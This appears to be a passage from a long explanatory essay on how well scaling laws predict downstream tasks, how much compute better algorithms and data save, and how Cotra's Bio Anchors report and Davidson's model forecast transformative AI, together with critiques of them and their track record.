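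*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) checked how often this works by re-examining 46 tasks from one of the favourable studies. Only 18 of them, or 39 percent, improved smoothly and predictably with scale. On the others, scores got worse, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to fit a curve, or showed no trend.

Small differences in experimental setup could change the result. On a test of common-sense questions, one group's models got better and then worse as their loss fell, while another group's improved steadily. The two groups trained on some of the same text but used different numbers of answer options, among other details. Lourie and colleagues also found that changing the text used to measure loss could reverse which of two training datasets seemed better for a task.

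Some of this disorder probably comes from using small models. The largest model in one of the two groups had 1 billion parameters, and that group showed no trend on a yes-or-no reading test, but a trend did appear in the other group, whose results covered a wider range of losses. The 39 percent figure is therefore better evidence against predicting a particular score from small models than against expecting larger models to improve overall.

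## 2013 to 2026: measuring how much compute better algorithms save

A scaling law describes one way of training models. A better method lets developers reach the same loss or test score with less compute, and the size of that saving is the compute-equivalent gain. If a new method matches the old one with a tenth of the compute, the gain is 10. The *S* in the formula for effective compute is the gain accumulated since a reference year, so anyone who uses effective compute in a forecast has to estimate how fast *S* grows.

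Counting saved compute also makes very different results comparable. An image classifier that goes from 94.99 to 99.99 percent accuracy has improved far more than one that goes from 89 to 94 percent, although both gained five points.

### From chess programs to image classifiers

Grace (2013) collected long-running performance records from six fields in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI. In several of these fields, Grace estimated how much programs had gained from faster hardware and attributed the rest to better algorithms. Chess programs had gained about 50 rating points a year for four decades, and hardware seemed to explain roughly half of that. The split was similar for Go and physics simulations.

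The rate of improvement varied a lot in other fields. Some programs for mixed integer programming, an optimisation problem common in planning and scheduling, had doubled in speed every year on the same hardware. Programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once had improved by only 5 to 15 percent a year in competitions.

Overall, Grace put the gains from algorithms at 50 to 100 percent of the gains from hardware. If hardware doubles every two years, effective compute then doubles every 12 to 16 months, even with a fixed budget. Grace warned that the figures were probably optimistic, because people tend to write about problems on which progress has been fast. The logic programs, for example, had improved much faster on problems that researchers picked afterwards than in the competitions. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017) gave the same range,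 with low confidence.

Grace could not express progress in machine learning as saved compute, because the records gave only accuracy. Hernandez and Brown measured the savings for image recognition in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* by retraining published networks and counting the operations each needed to match AlexNet's accuracy. By 2019, EfficientNet needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, because it made 22 times fewer passes through the training images and each pass took half as many operations. The compute required had halved every 16 months, and Ajeya Cotra used this rate as a reference point in a 2020 forecast of transformative AI.

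The result is quite sensitive to how the networks were trained. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data. If its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold. Hernandez and Brown also changed how the learning rate fell during training. This change often made the newer networks look two to four times as efficient but barely affected their final accuracy.

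Efficiency improved faster on other tasks. In translation, the Transformer of 2017 matched a 2014 system with 61 times less compute, so the compute needed halved every six months. The method cannot measure the progress that made AlexNet possible, because no earlier program had reached its accuracy. Hernandez and Brown thought that inventing a new ability might represent an efficiency gain of 100 times or more, so they regarded the 44-fold gain as an underestimate of progress in image recognition.

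### A halving every eight months

Retraining old language models at modern scale would cost too much, so Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated the gain statistically. They collected published results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on standard collections of text. They then fitted a version of the Chinchilla formula in which every parameter and every training token becomes more valuable over time:

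$$L = E + \frac{A}{(N e^{at})^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{(D e^{bt})^{\beta}}$$

Here *t* is the number of years since a reference date, and *a* and *b* are the rates at which newer methods make better use of parameters and text, respectively. Training compute is proportional to *N* × *D*, so effective compute grows at the rate *a* + *b*, and the compute needed for a given loss halves every ln 2/(*a* + *b*) years. The estimated halving time was 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

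Ho and colleagues estimate that this rate, extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, amounts to a gain of about 22,000-fold. That figure became well known, but the interval around it is very wide. Over ten years, halving the compute needed every 14.3 months gives a gain of about 340-fold, while halving it every 4.5 months gives about 100 million-fold. Training compute grew about a millionfold over the period, so it probably contributed more than algorithms did.

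Ho and colleagues noted that their data did not directly show a gain of even 10,000-fold. They also warned that some methods may save a lot of compute in large models but little in small ones, and that their formula cannot distinguish better algorithms from better training text.

The formula also assumes that all developers use equally good methods at any given time, another weakness that a lead author of the study discusses in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. In reality some developers are ahead, and they may also have the most compute, so the fit can attribute the effect of one advantage to the other. The economist Parker Whitfill argued that this could bias the estimate in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as low as one-ninth of the estimate. The lead author calls this potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal".

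### Looking for the 22,000-fold gain

Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tried to reproduce the gain by experiment in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, first released in 2025. They took a modern Transformer with only 3.6 million parameters, replaced its components one at a time with older ones, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss.

| Newer component | Compute-equivalent gain |
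|---|---|
| Rescaling the signals before each layer instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW, a newer rule for adjusting parameters | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding, a newer way to mark each token's position | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU, a newer formula for a neuron's output | 1.17 |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | Under 1.05 |

These gains are small, and multiplying them exaggerates their combined effect. The complete modern Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM, the type of network that most language models used before the Transformer. Multiplying the separately measured gains gave an estimate of 21.7 times. Testing components one at a time makes each look more important than it was. Gundlach and colleagues compare such tests to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it may run worse than it did in a Model T because the other parts do not suit it.

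Adding published estimates for things the team did not test, including better data, raised the total to about 76, but 22,000 is still about 290 times as large.

The team then trained LSTMs and Transformers of different sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with compute, from 7.9-fold at a loss of 5.3 to 29-fold at a loss of 4.4. Extrapolating the fitted curves to the compute that developers used in 2017 gives an advantage of about 77-fold.

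The advantage grows because the Transformer's curve is steeper. For each design, the loss above an irreducible level of 1.9 fell as a power of compute, with an exponent of 0.067 for LSTMs, 0.089 for an early Transformer and 0.093 for a modern one. If two methods follow power laws with exponents α_old and α_new, setting their losses equal shows how the gain *G* depends on the new method's compute:

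$$G(C) \propto C^{\,\alpha_{\text{new}}/\alpha_{\text{old}} - 1}$$

For the change from the LSTM to the early Transformer, the power is 0.089/0.067 − 1, or about 0.33. Ten times the compute therefore roughly doubles the Transformer's advantage. The two Transformers have nearly equal exponents, so the gain from one to the other barely changes with scale.

Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model in 2023, and multiplied the gains:

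| Change | Gain at 2023 compute |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to Transformers | 352 |
| The Chinchilla correction | 3.7 |
| All other changes | 2.6 |
| Total | About 3,360 |

The benefit of the Chinchilla correction also grows with scale. Together, the correction and the Transformer account for 88 percent of the total gain, measured in orders of magnitude. Most of the last row comes from an estimate in earlier research for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The 22,000 figure is 6.5 times the total, and better data or untested methods could explain the difference.

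The total of 3,360 is very uncertain. The final experiments took three days on eight graphics chips, and reaching the compute used in 2023 means extrapolating the LSTM curve by about five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues made the difference between the two exponents 25 percent larger or smaller, keeping the curves fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP, within the measured range, and got totals from 485 to 35,860. Researchers have also spent years learning to scale Transformers and hardly any time on scaling LSTMs, so better tuning of LSTMs might narrow the gap.

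The evidence for the general pattern is better. The experiments give good reason to think that a few changes produced most of the measured progress, and that those changes helped mainly because developers kept increasing compute. The Transformer and the Chinchilla correction supplied most of the gain in every version of the calculation, and an earlier study of speech data had also found a steeper curve for Transformers than for LSTMs.

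### Why there is no single rate of progress

Suppose developers adopted the Transformer in 2017, changed nothing afterwards and increased training compute 4.1-fold a year (the trend for notable models). The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM would grow by a factor of 4.1^0.33, or about 1.6, every year. A researcher who compared each year's model with an LSTM would report that algorithms were improving by about 60 percent a year, although nobody had improved them since 2017.

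Gundlach and colleagues make a similar calculation for a series of mixture-of-experts models of increasing size. The gain grows by 63 percent a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays constant at a factor of 2 when measured against ordinary Transformers. Both results are correct for the same models, so a rate of algorithmic progress means little without a stated baseline.

The measured gain also depends on the scale at which algorithms are compared. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published in August 2026, uses an earlier version of the MIT reconstruction that ran from 2017 to 2025. The total gain was 21,400-fold if compute grew as it actually did, but only 155-fold if it stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. The compute needed for the same performance halved about every 7 months in the first case and every 13 months in the second. Most of the 155-fold gain still comes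 from the Transformer. Forethought also cites studies in which the advantage of mixture-of-experts models grows with compute, reaching 7-fold in one and 20-fold in another. If these studies are right, even the 2.6 in the MIT team's last row depends partly on scale.

Large and small developers can therefore experience very different rates of progress. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of better algorithms may have produced only a 20-fold gain, compared with 32-fold from a decade of Moore's law.

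### Better data

None of these experiments tested better training data, which Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, considers the main source of the gains. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) proposes that forecasters model compute, algorithms and data separately, because "algorithmic progress" has come to mean whatever compute does not explain. Millidge argued mostly from experience and offered little detailed evidence.

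Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested the idea by taking a public training recipe and a public text dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025 and training models on combinations of recipe and dataset with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to that of OLMo 2, an open model. The earliest dataset had about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The latest datasets drew on the whole web, and their makers had trained programs to select the pages most likely to improve a model.

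Loss is a poor measure here because it depends on the test text. Patel and Han instead used ten fairly easy tests, most of them multiple-choice. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and six years of better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two effects were mostly independent. If they multiply, the total reduction is a factor of about 44, which means the compute needed halved every 13 months.

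A factor of 12 is much more than Gundlach and colleagues allowed for data. They relied on a comparison in which most older web collections were within a factor of three of one another, although the best new one was ten times as efficient. The choice of tests probably matters too, because collections filtered for useful, educational pages should help a model answer exam questions more than they help it predict ordinary web text.

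Patel and Han doubt that the ratio holds for the largest models. A small model has little capacity, so the quality of its training text matters a great deal, but a large model can learn even from mediocre text. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large model would have to train on the same pages dozens of times, which works worse than using more text of lower average quality. Forethought cites a study in which filtering stopped helping once compute was large enough.

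They also think measuring saved compute undervalues work on model design. Much of that work kept very large training runs from failing or running out of memory, so its main benefit was to let developers use more compute. An experiment at 10¹⁹ FLOP cannot detect this benefit, because a run of that size would have worked without it.

Patel and Han did not test training on text written by other models, which may account for a large part of recent gains. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the abilities of BERT, an older language model, with 3 percent of its training compute. But this saving was possible only because BERT had already been trained. Distillation therefore shows how little compute others need to copy an ability, but gives little evidence of how much is needed to create one.

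AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's language model nanochat shows how these sources of progress can combine. It matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs about $73 to train, whereas training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, roughly divides this 600-fold saving into factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from using the hardware more efficiently and 8 from better data. The figures are guesses chosen to fit the total, but they are consistent with Patel and Han's view that data contributed more than algorithms at this scale.

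### Estimates from benchmark scores

Studies of loss miss improvements that raise test scores without making a model better at predicting text. But a single test is informative only briefly, because models soon get nearly everything right. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines 38 tests into one scale. It gives each of 179 models a capability score and each test a difficulty, using the values that best reproduce 1,324 known results. Two models that never took the same test can then be compared through other models whose tests overlap with theirs.

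To turn capability into saved compute, they assumed that a model's capability *c* rises with the logarithm of its training compute *C*:

$$c = k \ln C + b$$

The slope *k* measures how much capability a developer gains by scaling up a fixed recipe, and *b* measures the quality of the recipe. If *b* rises by Δ*b* in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *e* to the power Δ*b*/*k*. The estimate of *k*, 0.168, is an average over three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with a single recipe at several sizes. Among leading models *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the required compute fell by a factor of about 6 each year.

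The main weakness is the slope, which is estimated from only three model families. The first two imply reductions of 5-fold and 4-fold a year, while Llama 3.1 implies 20-fold, a difference for which the study found no explanation. Including statistical error, the estimates range from 1-fold to 50-fold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also assumes that *k* is the same for old and new recipes, which rules out the steeper curves that Gundlach and colleagues found.

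The table converts the main estimates to annual rates.

| Source | What had to stay equal | Fall in required compute per year |
|---|---|---|
| *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* | Accuracy at recognising images | 1.7-fold |
| Ho and colleagues | Loss on standard texts | 2.7-fold |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | Loss, compared with LSTMs at growing scale | 2.1-fold |
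| Patel and Han | Scores on ten easy tests, at 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1.9-fold |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Capability across 38 tests | 6-fold |

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives even higher figures. It estimates how much less compute is needed each year to match an existing capability, and gets 60-fold by one method and 16-fold by another. It forecasts about 20-fold for the coming year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 200. Catching up is easier than advancing, because a follower can distill the leader's model and already knows that the goal is reachable.

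An Epoch AI essay found that published estimates of efficiency gains in pretraining range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Its author tried to include later stages of training as well, and guessed 10-fold a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50. The essay also explains why 10-fold is hard to believe. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which was released almost six years earlier and has a fairly similar design. Better data and steeper curves could explain much of that gain, though perhaps not all. Steeper curves cannot be the full explanation, because models improved considerably in the year before the essay without much growth in training compute.

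### What this does to forecasts

Many forecasts treat algorithms as a separate factor that grows at a constant rate. *The Colliding Exponentials of AI*, for example, compares a leading system of 2030 with one of 2020 by multiplying three gains: 100-fold to 1,000-fold from algorithms, 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold from larger budgets, and 8-fold to 13-fold from better hardware. The combined gain is between 800,000-fold and 130 million-fold. The algorithmic part, 1.6-fold to 2-fold a year, is low compared with later estimates. Multiplying the gains is a problem because it assumes that algorithms would have improved just as much if budgets had stayed the same.

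If part of the gain depends on scale, slower growth in compute also slows algorithmic progress. Suppose training compute grows fivefold a year and measured algorithmic gains grow threefold, so effective compute grows 15-fold. Then spending levels off and compute grows only 1.5-fold a year. If the algorithmic rate stays constant, effective compute still grows 4.5-fold. But suppose some of the gain came from a method whose advantage grows as compute to the power 0.33, as the Transformer's does over the LSTM. That method contributed a factor of 1.7 a year when compute grew fivefold, but contributes only 1.14 after the slowdown. Annual algorithmic gains therefore fall from threefold to twofold, and effective compute grows threefold a year. After five years, a forecast that assumes a constant algorithmic rate is about seven times too high.

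Forecasters can also count the same improvement twice. A scaling law fitted to Transformers already includes their steeper curve, so a forecaster who uses it to predict loss and then multiplies compute by a rate of progress measured against LSTMs counts the Transformer's growing advantage again. The forecast should use the rate of improvement over the models the scaling law was fitted to. On the MIT team's evidence, that improvement was much slower until 2023.

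Forecasters can also count hardware efficiency twice. In 2025 Dario Amodei guessed that algorithmic progress had reached about fourfold a year, and he included ways of running models more efficiently on the underlying chips. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that engineers do a lot of this work just to keep larger clusters as efficient as smaller ones. For example, a company's chips might have dropped from 60 to 40 percent of their top speed if engineers hadn't kept them at 60. A forecaster who assumes constant efficiency has already included that gain in the growth of compute.

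These corrections mostly lower the forecast, but others could raise it. Nearly all the estimates leave out at least part of what developers gain after pretraining. Forethought also argues that if each increase in compute makes new methods worthwhile, the methods that become useful at 10²⁷ FLOP or beyond may be better than any found so far, and past rates provide little evidence about them.

Whether these gains depend on scale also matters for policy. One proposed international agreement would cap training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP and restrict research on algorithms, partly because the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year. At that rate, after five years a developer could do under the cap what once took about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Forethought argues that if most gains depend on scale, a cap would stay effective for longer and the case for restricting research would be weaker. Distillation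 and better data count against this argument, because they help small training runs a great deal.

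## 2020 to 2026: brain-based requirements combined with measured trends

To turn a growth rate for effective compute into a date for transformative AI, a forecaster also needs to know how much effective compute transformative AI requires. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated both in a 2020 report usually called "Bio Anchors". Cotra based the requirement on biology, as Moravec had, and the growth rate on recent data about chip prices, developers' budgets and algorithms. Cotra also estimated how much compute it would take to train a model as capable as a person, which Moravec had not done.

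In *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra called the estimates "very much in flux" and asked readers not to share the report's main graphs on social media, but the draft became influential anyway. In *Biological Anchors* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander noted that this "informal" document was 169 pages long and likely to affect millions of dollars in funding.

### Carlsmith's estimate of the brain

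Cotra's starting point was a study by a colleague. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, looked for a computing speed that would be enough to do what a brain does, given the right software. One of Carlsmith's methods counts the signals that pass between neurons. A brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and on average a signal crosses each of them between once a second and once every ten seconds. If a computer needs 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of one signal, the total is

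$$(10^{13} \text{ to } 10^{15}) \times (1 \text{ to } 100) = 10^{13} \text{ to } 10^{17} \text{ FLOP per second}$$

Another method scales up from parts of the brain that programs can already imitate, as Moravec did with the retina. A third uses physics to set an upper limit. Erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, so a brain running on 20 watts can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second.

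Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to match the human brain's performance, and gave less than a 10 percent chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. An Nvidia V100, which cost $10,000 at the time, performed about 10¹⁴. By this estimate, ten V100s could match a brain with the right software, but no one knew how to write it.

### Six anchors

Cotra defined a transformative model as a single model that would amount to transformative AI if people ran many copies of it. The report used six "biological anchors" to estimate the compute needed to train one with 2020 methods. The medians and weights in the table come from a summary by Epoch AI. The last column compares each median with the 3 × 10²³ FLOP used to train GPT-3.

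| Anchor | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight | Orders of magnitude above GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime: what one brain computes while growing up | 10²⁸ | 5% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³² | 15% | 8.5 |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% | 9.5 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 11 |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁷ | 20% | 13.5 |
| Evolution: what all nervous systems have computed | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 17.5 |
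| None of these is enough | | 10% | |

The lifetime anchor estimates training compute from the computation a human brain performs while growing up. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for 32 years (a billion seconds) performs 10²⁴ FLOP. That is only about three times GPT-3's training compute, which would mean that developers in 2020 were already close to having enough compute for transformative AI. Cotra thought this implausible, and also noted that machines are often much less efficient than their natural counterparts. The report's median for this anchor is therefore 10,000 times higher.

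At the other extreme, the evolution anchor treats the whole history of animals with neurons as the training run. Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ such animals were alive at any time and that the average one computed about as much as a nematode, a tiny worm.

The three neural network anchors have 65 percent of the weight between them. They assume that the model must be about as powerful as a brain, and then estimate how much training a network of that size needs:

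$$C = F \times D \times H$$

*F* is the compute the model uses per "subjective second", the time it takes to process as much data as a person does in a second (three or four words for a language model). Karnofsky explains in *Forecasting transformative AI* that Cotra made the model ten times as large as a brain in case digital brains are less efficient, which makes *F* about 10¹⁶. *D* is the number of training examples, which Cotra took from scaling laws like Kaplan's. Its median is about 22 trillion.

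*H* is the effective horizon length, or how many subjective seconds the model has to work before anyone can tell whether a small change made it better or worse. A model that predicts the next word finds out immediately. One that learns to run a company might have to wait months for each lesson. The medium-horizon anchor covers 1,000 to a million seconds, with a midpoint of about 30,000, or roughly nine hours:

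$$10^{16} \times (2.2 \times 10^{13}) \times (3 \times 10^4) \approx 7 \times 10^{33} \text{ FLOP}$$

Further adjustments bring the median to 3 × 10³⁴. The genome anchor is similar, but it assumes a very long horizon and a model with only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes (about 750 million).

Cotra considered the horizon the largest source of uncertainty, because it could be anywhere from one second to a billion seconds. According to Karnofsky, technical reviewers found this part of the report the most contentious. Some thought Cotra had overestimated the compute needed to learn the important tasks. A model that has learned to write a good next sentence, for example, can write an essay by doing that repeatedly, without ever training on whole essays. If scientific research breaks down into short steps in the same way, the short-horizon anchor is the right one, and the compute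 requirement is 300 times lower than under the medium-horizon anchor.

### From a requirement to 2050

Cotra then projected how much compute developers could afford. She expected the most expensive training run of 2025 to cost $1 billion, at 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. After that, she expected the price of compute to halve every 2.5 years until it had fallen by about six orders of magnitude. Budgets would double about every two years, up to a limit of 1 percent of the GDP of the largest economy.

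Cotra based the budget for 2040 on companies' finances. The largest technology companies held $50 billion to more than $100 billion in cash and had market values near $1 trillion. They could perhaps borrow 10 to 50 percent of their market value for a promising enough project. Salaries, data and smaller experiments would take much of the money, leaving about $100 billion for the final training run.

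The algorithmic forecast had much less support. Cotra started from Hernandez and Brown's 16-month halving time for image recognition and lengthened it to between 2 and 3.5 years, depending on the anchor, because researchers could work directly on a narrow benchmark but nobody could yet measure progress on a transformative task. She acknowledged that algorithms had received the least attention of the report's four main components.

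The medium-horizon anchor shows how the projections for chip prices, algorithms and spending combine. By 2040 a dollar buys 64 times as much compute as in 2025, so $100 billion buys about 2.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Algorithms are by then a thousand times as efficient as in 2020, so this is equivalent to 2.6 × 10³³ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, about a twelfth of the requirement. Cotra capped algorithmic gains for this anchor at a thousandfold, so the remaining increase has to come from bigger budgets and cheaper chips, which meet the requirement in about 2044.

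Cotra repeated this calculation for the full range of requirements and found an 8 percent chance that the necessary compute would be affordable by 2030, 47 percent by 2050 and 78 percent by 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra described these results as close to her overall view in 2020 and moved her median to 2040.

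### Davidson's feedback loops

In Cotra's model, AI contributes nothing to its own development before the transformative system arrives. Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, changed this in a 2023 model in which AI takes over work gradually. The effective compute of the largest AI system determines what share of economic tasks AI could perform, with each task weighted by its economic value in 2020. Davidson's central estimate was that raising this share from 1 to 20 percent takes two orders of magnitude more effective compute, and raising it from 20 to 100 percent takes another four.

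Automation then speeds up the growth in effective compute. AI systems that can do part of the research on chips and algorithms add to the research effort, and each doubling of the effort on software produces 1.25 doublings of efficiency. Investors also "wake up" once AI can do a substantial share of valuable work, and pay for more chips and larger training runs. Without these effects, effective compute growing 2.5-fold a year would take ten years to increase by four orders of magnitude. Most of the acceleration comes near the end, when few research tasks still need people.

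*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026) reports that this brought the median for human-level AI forward from 2053 to 2043. With its standard settings, Davidson's model reached full automation of the economy in about 2040. The standard requirement was 10³⁶ FLOP with 2022 algorithms, so the model still depended on an estimate of the compute required, like Cotra's.

### Whether the brain is a useful guide

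Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, argued that no such estimate could work. The essay is a series of dialogues, the first with an imaginary Moravec, and it treats the date of AGI as depending on three factors. The first, computing power, grows steadily enough to graph. The second, knowledge of how to build minds, also grows but is much harder to measure. The third is how much computing power AGI takes at each level of knowledge, and Yudkowsky wrote that people know almost nothing about it. He compared this to a joke law under which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Even if the law were exactly true, nobody could use it to date the end of the world without knowing the current minimum.

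In Yudkowsky's view, the brain shows only how much computation evolution's design needs, not how much an AI would need. He was confident that a good enough designer could match a mind with less computation than a brain uses. Neurons rarely fire more than 200 times a second, so a brain must do an enormous number of things at once, whereas a chip can perform billions of steps in sequence. A fast sequential machine can imitate a slow parallel one, but a slow parallel machine often can't imitate a fast sequential one. A designer who knew less might need far more computation than a brain uses.

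The scaling law behind Chinchilla suggests that brains and models differ in how they trade size against data. One reader of *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* pointed out that an animal can double its experience only by living twice as long or taking in information twice as fast. Large brains may therefore have evolved to make the most of scarce experience. A developer can buy more text, and so might match a brain with a much smaller model trained for much longer. Another reader replied that good text is scarce too, and that learning quickly from little data is a large part of what people mean by intelligence.

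Karnofsky agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still found Cotra's method useful. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he argued that training one giant model by brute force is among the least clever routes to transformative AI, so the date when someone can afford it is a rough upper limit. Cotra defended the median on similar grounds. She argued that researchers would probably have found other routes by the time brute force was affordable, and that leaving better methods out of the model would offset leaving out delays such as regulation.

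This is a reasonable defence of the report as evidence that transformative AI was likely within the century, but a weaker defence of 2050 as the median. If researchers have 30 years to find something better than brute force, they will probably find it before the 30 years are up, as Yudkowsky pointed out when arguing for earlier dates. Delays would cancel out the better methods only if the two effects were about the same size, and the report measured neither.

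*A review of the Bio Anchors report* identified the same gap from the opposite perspective. People who think the brain has some "special sauce" that current AI lacks can add as many orders of magnitude as they like to the compute requirement, and nothing in the calculation would change their minds.

### Whether a few weak numbers decide the result

Nostalgebraist, the blogger who had expected little from larger language models, made a more technical criticism of Bio Anchors. As Alexander recounts it, nostalgebraist thought the elaborate model mostly restated the assumption that Moore's law would continue. If computing gets cheaper for long enough, developers can eventually afford any amount of it, even enough to rerun evolution. Nostalgebraist added, almost as an aside, that without Moore's law the forecast depended on a trend in algorithmic progress, which Cotra had spent little time on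 and had based on one paper about image classifiers.

*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* also observed that Cotra had put most of the work into the 2020 requirement, a distribution spanning more than 20 orders of magnitude, and relatively little into the growth rates.

Forecasts from a 2022 tournament soon showed how much those rates mattered. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament, which included 80 "superforecasters", people with excellent records on earlier questions. Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, put predictions from about 30 of them into Cotra's model without changing the requirement. These superforecasters expected budgets for the largest training run to double every 8.4 years and the price of compute to halve every 4.1 years. With these inputs, the model's median date for transformative AI moved to about 2090,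 forty years later than Cotra's.

Changing the requirement could move the date just as far in the other direction. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who expected transformative AI much sooner, recalls adjusting each number in Cotra's spreadsheet to fit his own judgement and getting a median of about 2030. He thought this was the right way to use the model because it made people state exactly where they disagreed. Yudkowsky asked what the model contributed if it could produce 2030 or 2050 equally well. Kokotajlo answered that working through it had changed his intuitions. That is a real benefit, but it means the spreadsheet is a tool for organising judgement, and its output is not independent evidence for a date.

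### How the growth forecasts did

Cotra's forecast of $1 billion at 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar implied that the largest training run of 2025 would use 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Grok 4, the largest run of that year known to Epoch AI, used about 5 × 10²⁶. That is very close for a forecast made five years earlier, when the largest language model had used less than a thousandth as much compute.

Two errors in Cotra's 2020 forecast partly cancelled out. By 2022 Cotra had noticed that the report priced compute using an outdated chip, ignored the discounts that large companies get and underestimated how efficiently they use their hardware. Correcting these mistakes raised the estimate of how much compute a dollar buys about tenfold. Cotra also became less confident that anyone would spend $1 billion on one run by 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released early that year, cost an estimated $400 million. The superforecasters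 did much worse. They expected the most expensive run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million, but Hadshar reports that developers had already passed this in 2023.

Alexander likewise finds that Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and prices, and attributes the error in their dates to underestimating algorithmic progress. They assumed gains of about 30 percent a year, but the measured rate was about 200 percent, a tripling each year. The unadjusted image-recognition data would have given about 70 percent, so Cotra's decision to slow that trend explains roughly a third of the error in the rate, measured in orders of magnitude. The rest comes from using image classifiers to predict progress in language models.

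Alexander writes that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year and that it actually grew 10.7-fold. John Crox, who updated Davidson's model in 2025, put the originally assumed growth at about 2.5-fold, which matches the original settings better. Davidson's inputs multiply to roughly 2.4-fold a year before AI starts to help with research. Cotra's rates after 2025 give about the same result, with budgets growing 1.41-fold, compute per dollar 1.32-fold and algorithms about 1.3-fold. Alexander's 3.6 is probably a slip, because it is also his article's figure for measured growth in physical compute.

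Cotra assumed much faster growth before 2025, however, with budgets doubling every six months. The table separates the two periods.

| Annual growth | Cotra, 2020 to 2025 | Cotra, after 2025 | Measured, according to Alexander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 5.3-fold | 1.9-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3-fold | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Effective compute | About 7-fold | About 2.4-fold | 10.7-fold |

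Cotra was therefore right about compute up to 2025 and wrong about algorithms. But the median of 2050 depends mostly on the slow growth Cotra assumed after 2025, and a year and a half of data is too little to judge that assumption. Developers' budgets have so far grown much faster than the assumed 41 percent a year, but that rate could still turn out to be about right if chip supply or financing forces developers to slow down.

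### Twelve orders of magnitude

Alexander describes the forecast as a matter of crossing about twelve orders of magnitude. At a constant growth rate *g*, that takes 12/log₁₀ *g* years:

| Annual growth in effective compute | Years to gain 12 orders of magnitude | Date, starting from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold, from the original settings | 30 | 2050 |
| 3.6-fold, Alexander's figure for those settings | 22 | 2042 |
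| 10.7-fold, as measured | 12 | 2032 |

Growth of 2.5-fold a year gives almost exactly Cotra's median date, and the measured growth rate gives a date that many forecasters now find plausible. The growth rate could therefore account for most of the difference between 2050 and 2032, with no change to the brain-based requirement.

The error in this calculation comes from underestimating both algorithmic progress and growth in compute, and correcting either one alone removes most of it. If Cotra had assumed threefold algorithmic gains but kept the slow growth in compute, the wait would have been 16 years. With the measured growth in compute and the original algorithmic rate, it would have been 18 years.

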